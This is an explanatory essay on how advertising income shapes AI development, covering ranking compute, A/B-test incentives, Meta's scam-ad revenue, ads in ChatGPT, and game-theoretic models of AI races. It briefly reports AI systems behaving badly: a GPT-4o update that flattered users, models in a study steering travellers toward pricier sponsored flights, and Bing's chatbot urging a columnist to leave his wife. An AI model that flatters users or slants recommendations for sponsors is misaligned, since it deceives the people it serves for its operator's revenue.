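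Some of these companies' funding did come from advertising. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and xAI had a close relationship with X, Musk's social network. But OpenAI led in language models for years, and its main backer was a software company.

Advertising income isn't enough to reach the frontier either. Google had the money, the chips and the inventors of the transformer, and OpenAI still got ahead of it. Meta had one of the most profitable recommendation businesses in the world but didn't release Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its "first frontier model", until October 2026. The income seems to have let both companies keep trying after they fell behind. An independent lab that disappoints its investors may not be able to pay for the next model.

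This income also affected how Meta released its models. For years Meta let most people download Llama for free. A lab that depended on selling access to its models could hardly have afforded to do the same. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave Llama away because it earned its money from ads, so a free model didn't undercut its main product, and because the first Llama wasn't good enough to compete with the best paid models.

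### Does ad income favor a few large companies?

Economists use two ideas to explain why a few companies might come to dominate AI. An industry has economies of scale when the average cost falls as a company produces more, as it does when a company spreads the cost of training a model over more users. Economies of scope arise when one company can make two products for less than two separate companies could:

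cost(ads and general AI together) < cost(ads alone) + cost(general AI alone)

The chips that Meta bought for Reels and a language model that both answers questions and labels videos are plausible examples of economies of scope. Korinek and Vipra find significant economies of scale and scope in AI and think they could concentrate the market over time. But competition was fierce when they wrote. Sixteen labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models.

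Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the competition will last. Training the best model is extremely expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, because methods improve and each further gain at the frontier takes much more compute than the last. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost. They also think that user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, so good training problems are worth more than records of what people typed or clicked.

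If they are right about data, clicks from billions of users do little to help Google and Meta build frontier models. A search engine or feed would then have one fewer way to help a company build general AI.

Their argument about fast followers may support the opposite conclusion. If rivals can copy a new model within six months, its developer has only that long to earn back the cost before the price falls. A lab that depends on model sales will then struggle to pay for its next model, while a company earning $200 billion a year from ads can accept the loss to stay competitive. Cheap copying would keep AI affordable for users but leave the most advanced models to companies with other income. Google Cloud's rapid growth suggests that selling AI can pay well in 2026, so this hasn't happened yet.

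Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out companies that own several stages of production, such as chips, data centers and models. They think the effect of such ownership is hard to predict, and point out that Google's TPUs brought competition to a chip market that NVIDIA nearly monopolized. They therefore don't answer the concern that a few companies could use advertising profits to pay for every stage at once.

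### Insurance or justification?

In October 2025, Zuckerberg argued for building computing capacity early, with Meta's ad business limiting the risk. Meta would have the chips ready if superintelligence arrived soon, but if it took longer, the company could use the spare compute to improve its core business, which could profitably use much more than it had. In the worst case, Meta would build more slowly for a while until it needed the capacity it already had. On this account, better ranking makes a large investment in general AI safer, and a company without a feed can't invest as much.

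The insurance's value depends on how much revenue the spare chips would add. Suppose Meta uses $3 billion worth of chips to scale its ranking models, and a failed frontier project frees another $50 billion worth. Suppose also that the chips last five years and Meta's ad revenue stays at $252 billion a year. Ranking would then have almost 18 times as much compute, or about 1.25 tenfold increases.

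| Revenue gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra revenue per year | Share of the $50 billion recovered in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| 0.5% | $1.6 billion | 16% |
| 3% | $9.4 billion | 94% |

The 3% in the last row is almost certainly too high, and the table leaves out the cost of electricity, so ranking would probably recover only a small part of the money. Ranking was much better insurance in 2022, when Meta needed chips for Reels anyway and the extra order was far smaller.

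By July 2026 Meta also had the option of renting out its spare chips. Zuckerberg said that other companies were offering to rent its compute for much more than Meta had paid for it. Renting could recover more money than using the chips for ranking. But if general AI disappointed everyone, other companies would have spare chips at the same time as Meta and the rental price would collapse, while demand for better ad ranking wouldn't disappear in the same way.

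Executives may instead want to build general AI for other reasons, such as ambition or fear of rivals, and mention ranking because investors can see the results. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that Meta's ads were growing faster than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off". But growth in ad revenue only shows that the investment in ads is paying off, and Li had said that the frontier lab's needs were growing faster. Announcing a large number of chips can also help with hiring, because researchers want to work at companies that have them. Fortune thought this was why Zuckerberg gave the exact number of GPUs in 2024.

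Both explanations could be partly true. Zuckerberg has openly said that general AI is the main purpose of the investment and that ranking is the fallback. The evidence suggests that he overstates how much of the investment the fallback would cover.

Outsiders could settle much of this if Meta published how it divides its chip-hours among training ranking models, running them, training frontier models and serving other AI products. It would also need to publish how much revenue each large increase in ranking compute added, including the increases that added less than expected. Alphabet could publish the same information for Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February 2026 that the company estimates the return on each proposed investment and uses those estimates to allocate money, so much of the information must already exist.

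The most useful figure would be how much of the frontier lab's compute each company expected its ads business to use, and at what return, when it approved the spending. If the expected return covered most of the cost, ranking did make the investment safer. If the company made no estimate, or expected the return to cover only a few percent of the cost, then the ads business funded general AI but gave the company very little reason to build it.

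## How do these incentives affect what gets built?

Companies that depend on advertising tend to build whatever improves metrics they can measure within a few weeks. They give less weight to effects that take months to appear or that fall on people outside the company. This can happen without anyone wanting a harmful product, because it follows from how companies choose among hundreds of possible changes. Some companies run longer tests, which correct part of the problem.

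### How a test decides what ships

A team that wants to change a ranking model usually has to show in an A/B test that the change improves certain measures, such as watch time or revenue, without making others much worse. Whoever picks the measures and the length of the test therefore has a lot of influence over the product.

Suppose a video app starts favoring clips that hold back their ending. People watch 1% longer from the first week, but they enjoy the app less, and each month an extra 0.4% of them stop using it. The effect on the group's total watch time is then roughly

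change in total watch time = 1% − 0.4% × months

| Length of test | Watch time per active user | Total watch time of the group | People who say they are satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +1% | +0.9% | 60% (no change) |
| 3 months | +1% | −0.2% | 59.5% |
| 6 months | +1% | −1.4% | 59% |

A company that ends the test after a week ships the change. A company that runs the test for six months but measures watch time per active user also ships it, because that average excludes the people who left. The company will reject the change only if it runs the test for months and also counts the people who left or asks users how they feel.

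Few people answer surveys, so small drops in satisfaction are hard to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 59% takes about 38,000 answers in each group, and detecting a fall of 0.2 points takes almost a million. If 25 changes each lower satisfaction by 0.2 points, it falls by 5 points in total, quite possibly without any single test showing a decline.

If a change would raise ad revenue by 1%, waiting six months to launch it costs Meta up to $1.3 billion. A common compromise is to launch the change but keep a small group of users on the old version for months. The company gets most of the extra revenue immediately and can still detect harm that appears slowly, although by then somebody has to argue for removing a feature that did well in its first test.

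Some effects would never appear in the table, however long the test ran. If people sleep less because of the extra viewing, some of the harm falls on their families and employers. This is an external harm, meaning it falls on people other than the company that profits, and the company has no commercial reason to measure it.

The example is deliberately a bad case. Short-run engagement is often a decent guide to what keeps people using an app. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer over the long run than users with chronological ones. But individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, as Cunningham also notes, so a team can meet its target with a change that leaves the company worse off.

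### What people click on and what they say they want

Ranking by clicks can harm users when they click on things they are not glad to have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

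Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

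The study covers one site at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The team also built a feed from the tweets that participants said they valued. That feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from including fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The study therefore doesn't show that Twitter should simply have asked people what they wanted.

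Two smaller studies also support this. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged a news feed the way they wanted it, and their arrangements resembled the engagement-maximizing feed less than a random order did. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. When people filled in a structured form instead, the gap shrank to 33% against 28%, so a company that uses such a form may wrongly conclude that asking users what they want doesn't help.

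Unlike these studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people live with a different feed. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones.

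On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between how people rated their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it had previously grown every two and a half years.

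So a platform could apparently adopt a somewhat healthier feed without losing much use, and use of X might even increase. But people in the alternative groups reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, mostly because of two feeds, one that inserted news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so some of the extra time people spent on X may have shifted from their phones. Losing even a few seconds of use a day could matter to a company that considers a 0.02% improvement in prediction error worth having.

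Companies can also fail when they try to reduce use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep. In a randomized experiment, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

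Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders revealed this interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. This explanation fits the changes in what people saw, but it comes from a single campaign. If it is right, people's responses to a well-meant feature can become training data that a system optimized for engagement uses to increase engagement further.

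### Scam ads and the cost of removing them

The platform in the sleep campaign didn't know what would happen, but Meta had much better information about scam ads. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, a November 2025 article by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, described internal Meta documents and was part of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta also estimated that its apps showed users 15 billion scam ads a day.

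Fortune (2025) reported that Meta banned advertisers only if it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. Below that level, Meta often let suspects keep advertising, sometimes at a higher price. A higher price makes a suspect's ads less likely to win an auction, but Meta earns more from each ad that does win.

A little arithmetic shows what the 95% threshold implies. If p is the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, banning it makes sense when

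p × cost of leaving a scammer > (1 − p) × cost of banning an honest advertiser

When an advertiser is 95% likely to be a scammer, banning it and leaving it are equally bad choices if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer. That ratio could be right for Meta, which loses a customer when it bans an honest advertiser and gets paid when it leaves a scammer. The ratio is much harder to defend when the victims' losses are included. Some caution is still fair, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook.

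According to the documents, Meta also limited how much revenue it was willing to lose by cracking down on suspicious advertisers. Fortune describes this "guardrail" as 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. That is only about 1.5% of what Meta thought it was earning from scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The largest fine it expected was therefore less than two months of income from those ads.

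Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but didn't provide a better one. A spokesman told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also told the British consumer group Which? that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months and that it had removed over 134 million scam ads in 2025.

The documents partly support Meta on the guardrail. They include a plan to cut revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% of the total to 7.3% in 2025, and to 5.8% by 2027. The first cut is almost 19 times as large as the guardrail, so the guardrail can't have capped every reduction. It may have applied to one team or one set of measures. But the plan was gradual, and *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* cites a concern inside Meta that cutting this revenue abruptly could upset its business projections.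 Meta could calculate the lost revenue precisely and set a budget for it, but had no comparable reason to add up what users were losing to scammers.

### When companies accept a short-term loss

Facebook is the best-known case of a company giving up engagement. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, and said he expected people to spend less time there. Later that month, he said that an earlier change to show fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Both changes show that Facebook was considering more than short-term watch time.

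Facebook now gave more weight to comments and reshares, and angry posts attract plenty of both. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned about this and that Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce interactions. Zuckerberg denied that Facebook promoted anger for profit, and argued that advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts. Facebook had accepted a loss on one measure of engagement, but then ranked posts by another that had its own side effects.

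Long experiments provide stronger evidence, because they show that restraint can pay.

- **Pandora**, a music service, varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. People who heard more ads listened less, and the long-run effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have found.
- **Google** studied how people learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones. In 2015 its researchers reported that this work had led the company to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.
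- **Facebook** tried sending people fewer notifications. Its data scientists wrote in 2022 that visits fell at first, but recovered and eventually rose above their old level.

Companies can also rank by better signals than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, concluded that using surveys and measures of quality can raise retention more than using engagement alone. The difficulty is mostly technical, since there are far fewer survey answers than clicks. *Retentive Relevance* found that a survey question about people's future intentions was better than their engagement at predicting whether they would return the next day. A social media platform then built a model of the answers into its live ranking. Pinterest also uses stated preferences, such as which skin tone or hair pattern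 people want to see first. MediaPost quotes two Pinterest employees warning that ranking purely for engagement can surface "low-quality" or even harmful content.

In all these cases, the harm eventually reduced the company's own revenue or usage, which gave it a reason to look for the harm and fix it. A longer test would not have created the same reason to fix harm to a fraud victim who keeps using Facebook, or to someone who never used it.

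Customers can punish a company for harming others by leaving, but how much this affects the company depends on who its customers are. In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because most of it came from millions of smaller businesses. X relied more on large brands, and in 2023 Elon Musk said its advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

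### Do the same pressures reach AI assistants?

Choosing models by A/B test caused problems in AI assistants before advertising did. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it partly because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained publicly. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so any company that selects models by users' immediate reactions can have this problem, however it makes money.

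Ads arrived in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in less than 200 days. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. A custom language model now infers what a person wants over several messages and helps run the ad auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

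Its rivals have made different choices.

| Assistant | Advertising in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads on the free and Go plans, in 89 countries by October |
| Google AI Mode | Labeled ads alongside answers, including follow-up questions in the United States |
| Google's Gemini app | Google is hiring a director to build ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in search and answers |
| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to personalize ads in its other apps |
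| Claude | Anthropic promised in February to keep it free of ads |

Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that the listing describes using several messages in a chat to find relevant ads, and that Google later made the job title less explicit. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, connects the plan to slower growth in Google's advertising business.

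OpenAI has made the most specific promises about ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads will be kept separate from answers and do not influence them. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and that OpenAI puts user trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics. For AI Mode, Google promises only clear labels that distinguish ads from ordinary recommendations (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) had found no publicly documented system that auctioned places inside the text of an answer.

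Outsiders can't easily check promises like OpenAI's. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't audit whether training has tilted answers toward a product. A company could also keep its promise and still feel some pressure from ad revenue. Suppose one version of an assistant settles a question in one message, while another takes three and so has three chances to show an ad. If ad revenue is among the measures that decide a launch, the slower version has an advantage, even though no advertiser has influenced its answers. OpenAI's statement about time spent should rule this out, but outsiders can't confirm that unless the company publishes its launch criteria.

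The pressure from advertising is probably weak so far. A billion dollars a year in ad revenue from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per user, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. Many users don't see ads, so the figure is higher for those who do. In December 2025, OpenAI postponed its advertising work so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, PPC Land reported. The pressure would grow if ads became the company's main source of income.

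### What sponsored answers could look like

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 23 models do when a company asks them to favor a sponsor. The models acted as travel assistants, with instructions that suggested steering people toward sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flights cost about twice as much as the alternatives. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. When users had already chosen a product, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94% of cases.

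The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results don't show that any company is doing this. They do suggest that a company could often sell recommendations without retraining its model, by adding a sentence or two of instructions. Company policies seem to do more to keep sponsors out of the answers than any tendency of the models to refuse such instructions.

Users can partly protect themselves by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models with such requests added. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. This helps only users who suspect they need it, since those who trust the assistant have no reason to ask.

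There is little evidence on how real ads affect ChatGPT's users. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users dismissed few ads, but gave no figures. The test was then just over six weeks old, and Pandora's listeners took far longer to react fully. The results for advertisers are more precise. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer credited to ChatGPT ads than per customer from its paid search ads, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), though some of the customers credited to ChatGPT might have signed up anyway.

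Research on Amazon's product search suggests that labeling ads and separating them from ordinary results may not be enough to protect users. The Conversation's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) describes this research, in which the most-clicked ads were 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon labels its ads, and its ordinary results could have been unbiased, but people clicked on whatever was at the top, and those places had gone to ads. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that it chooses results for relevance, price and delivery speed, among other things.

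ChatGPT's ads began at the bottom of answers. By October OpenAI was also testing a much more prominent placement, with ads that appear while people wait for a reply (Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Ads can become harder to ignore in this way even if the answers stay independent of them.

### Who chooses the objective?

*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) describes AI as a way of maximizing a measurable objective, and argues that people usually disagree about AI because they want different objectives. Most of the remedies so far assume that companies could measure something better, which Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks misses the main problem. An engagement-ranked feed may work exactly as its owner intended, and the question is then why the owner should be the one to choose its objective.

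Kasy argues that, in practice, whoever controls the data, compute, expertise and energy chooses an AI system's objective. Scaling laws strengthen that control, because companies that can afford a lot of data and compute gain an advantage. Giving individuals rights over their own data wouldn't change much, since a model can learn a pattern from other people's data and apply it to someone who shared none. Kasy therefore wants the people affected to have a vote on the objective. One of his proposals is a randomly selected panel, like a jury, that meets regularly to hear evidence and decide.

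The scam-ad documents are good evidence for this view. Meta had an estimate of how much it earned from scams and a plan to reduce that amount, so a better measure of scams would not have determined how quickly it should act. A panel that included fraud victims would probably have accepted a larger loss of revenue. The Twitter audit also supports this view. Participants' preferred feeds had less anger but also fewer opposing views, and a company cannot learn from any measurement which of those matters more.

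But Kasy is too quick to set measurement aside. The platform with the sleep campaign had chosen an objective many people would approve of, and its recommender produced the opposite. A citizens' panel that voted for less late-night use would have had the same problem, and would have needed engineers, long experiments and honest surveys to notice it. The panel would also have to decide what to do if users moved to an app without one. The six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X suggests that users might not move in large numbers, at least if the changes are as mild as those it tested.

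## Why would a clear payoff make an AI race harder to slow?

Companies sometimes race even though all of them would rather stop. In that case, an agreement they trusted would be enough to slow them down. But if racing pays well, they don't want an agreement, and anyone who wants a slower race has to overcome their opposition. A simple model with two companies shows how a higher payoff can turn companies that would welcome an agreement into companies that oppose one.

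### Two companies deciding whether to scale

Suppose each company decides whether to scale its AI models. A company that scales gains b from having a better product, takes s from its rival as customers switch, and pays a cost c. It also causes external harm h. Each of the two companies eventually bears a fraction f of that harm, for example through lawsuits or a worse reputation for the whole industry. A company scales if

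b + s > c + f × h

The rival's decision doesn't affect this choice, because if the rival scales, the company loses s and bears some of the harm the rival causes, whether or not the company itself scales.

Suppose scaling gives a company a better product worth $3 billion (b) and $4 billion taken from its rival (s), but costs $5 billion (c) and causes $10 billion of harm (h), of which each company bears 5% (f). Both companies scale, because each would gain $7 billion and pay $5.5 billion, including its share of the harm it causes. But each takes $4 billion from the other, so those gains cancel out. Each is left with a better product worth $3 billion, a cost of $5 billion, and a $1 billion share of the harm from both, so it loses $3 billion. Now suppose the better product is worth $8 billion and everything else stays the same.

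| Result, billions of dollars | b = 3 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company scales | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one scales | It gains 1.5, its rival loses 4.5 | It gains 6.5, its rival loses 4.5 |
| Both scale | Each loses 3 | Each gains 2 |
| Companies and public together, if both scale | Lose 24 | Lose 14 |

With b at 3, both companies would welcome a binding pact. With b at 8, neither wants one, because together they gain $4 billion from the race. Everyone else loses $18 billion, for a net loss of $14 billion. A clear payoff can therefore turn a coordination problem among companies into a conflict between companies and the public.

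The higher payoff makes the world's total loss from the race smaller than it was when b was 3, but it also removes the companies' reason to stop.

| Value of the better product (b) | Outcome, with the other numbers unchanged |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Neither company scales |
| 1.5 to 6 | Both scale, and both would prefer a pact |
| 6 to 15 | Both scale and are glad to, but everyone together loses |
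| Above 15 | Both scale, and the gains exceed the harm |

The payoff also affects whether a pact would last. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and breaking the pact sets off a race that never ends. With b at 3, a company that cheats gains 1.5 this year and then loses 3 every year after, so both companies have a good reason to keep the pact even without a court to enforce it. With b at 8, the cheater gains 6.5 this year and 2 every year after, so the threat of resuming the race doesn't deter it.

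Making companies pay for more of the harm would bring their interests closer to the public's. With b at 8, the two companies would want a pact once each paid for more than 15% of the harm. For each to hold back without a pact, its share, f, would have to exceed 70%, so together they would pay for more than the total harm. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, but a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

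The model leaves out the benefits to users and advertisers, so h has to mean the harm that remains after subtracting them. For a slightly better ad ranker, h could be close to zero, and there would be little reason to slow the race. The argument matters most for frontier models, where h could be very large and nobody has measured it.

### Why predictable returns remove a reason to wait

The certainty of a payoff affects investment decisions separately from its size. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained that a company that can't recover its money once invested may do well to postpone an investment, even if it expects to profit, because waiting lets it learn more before it commits.

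Suppose a new model costs a company $5 billion to build and has an equal chance of earning $9 billion or $3 billion. Building it now brings an expected profit of $1 billion. If the company can wait a year to learn how much the model would earn, it will build only if the answer is $9 billion, which raises the expected profit to $2 billion. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $1 billion.

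Now suppose the company knows in advance, from scaling laws and A/B tests, that the model will earn $6 billion. Building it still brings a profit of $1 billion, but the company has nothing to learn by waiting, so every month of delay costs it money.

Ad ranking is fairly close to this predictable case, while frontier models have been a much bigger gamble. Yet Meta's executives said that the frontier lab's needs were growing the most. If certainty were the main reason companies hurried, Meta would have expanded its ranking models fastest and waited on general AI.

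Fear of coming second probably explains more of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same theory of waiting, but points out that waiting loses its value if the winner gets a sizable advantage. In the example above, a company that expected to lose $1 billion of business to a rival during the year would build immediately, however uncertain the returns. The paper concludes that even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe may not deter anyone in such a race. A company that expects its rival to take the same risk anyway does little to protect itself by holding back.

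The harm from scaling can also be uncertain even when the revenue is predictable. Suppose the harm of 10 per company in the two-company model is an average, with a 10% chance that both companies' scaling causes harm of 100 each and a 90% chance that neither causes any. With b at 8, each company gains 3 if scaling is harmless and loses 7 if it is harmful. Finding out before scaling would save each company 0.7 on average. It would save the companies and the public together 19.4 on average, because their combined loss in the harmful case is 194. The public therefore has a much stronger reason to wait than the companies do.

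Learning that the harm is large might not stop the companies from scaling. If they learned that it was 100, each would still scale, because b + s (12) would exceed c + fh (10). Both would lose 7, so both would want a pact.

### What the published models add

The two-company model treats the harm as fixed, but developers also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

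A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses

safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. If differences in skill are large, cutting corners gains a team little, so it takes more care. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2.

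| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand makes a race more dangerous, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to take more risk.

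These teams cut corners even though a disaster leaves them with nothing. So a race can be dangerous even if the racers suffer as much as everyone else, and all of them would give something up to escape it. But Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1, so their model doesn't directly show what happens when AI becomes more profitable. A bigger profit raises the danger if the winner keeps it all, because it widens the gap between winning and losing. It doesn't necessarily raise the danger in a market such as advertising, where Google and Meta both earn a great deal.

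In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered companies in a race that may never end. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but noted that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also mostly assumed, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating companies this way could make them behave this way.

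They found that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share large gains from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if everyone cheats. In the two-company model, raising b from 3 to 8 leaves the loss to a cheating rival at 4.5 but raises the gain from cheating from 1.5 to 6.5, and the companies now profit when everyone cheats. They would therefore need to trust each other much more in order to cooperate.

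Countries face a similar problem. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state uses the technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly capable, it takes the risk to get ahead, and the danger falls if it catches up.

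A company with huge advertising profits and a disappointing frontier model is somewhat like that capable but trailing state, because it can afford to keep racing and may have to take risks to win. Ranking could therefore make a frontier race more dangerous by keeping more companies in it, even if it gave none of them a reason to build general AI. The comparison is loose, because the states in the model compete for a decisive military or political advantage, and Meta can do very well from advertising without winning one.

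Research on self-enforcing agreements supports the main claim more directly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which a trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range. Higher rewards therefore make a pact possible in fewer cases.

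In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how fast a whole economy should adopt a powerful technology while it is still learning about the dangers. They found that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

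Companies that don't pay for all the damage would respond to the same growth by adopting the technology sooner, so a better payoff can widen the disagreement from both sides. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz summarized their tentative recommendation as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on particular uses.

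### The search race after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue.

Most of that money would have come from Google, so in the two-company model it belongs to s rather than b. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times that the profit margin on search would keep falling, and that this would hurt Google more because it had a large search business to defend. Google would have benefited from a pact to leave search alone, but Microsoft had little reason to accept one.

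There is good evidence that both companies hurried.

- **Bing.** The New York Times reported that a Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. Soon after the launch, the chatbot told one of the newspaper's columnists that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions each.
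- **Bard.** Google announced its own chatbot the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and that one had warned its scuba diving advice could kill people. Its safety reviewers thought it wasn't ready, but senior managers approved a limited launch.
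- **AI Overviews.** In May 2024 Google brought AI summaries to all American searchers. Some of them advised people to put glue on pizza or eat a small rock every day. Google replied that many of the odd results came from unusual queries, and made more than a dozen technical changes.

AI Overviews are weaker evidence of haste than the two chatbots, since Google had tested them with volunteers for about a year. A company that isn't rushing can still miss errors that appear only when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

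There is much less evidence of harm. The false answers embarrassed Google and Microsoft, and some could have hurt people, but there are no well-documented injuries from which to judge how much harm the rush did. The companies themselves bore much of the damage, as the fall in Alphabet's share price showed, and they fixed the most visible problems quickly. The contest therefore shows that a rival can make a careful company lower its standards for a launch, but not that the company would do so if a mistake could kill many people, or that it would fix a problem whose victims weren't its customers.

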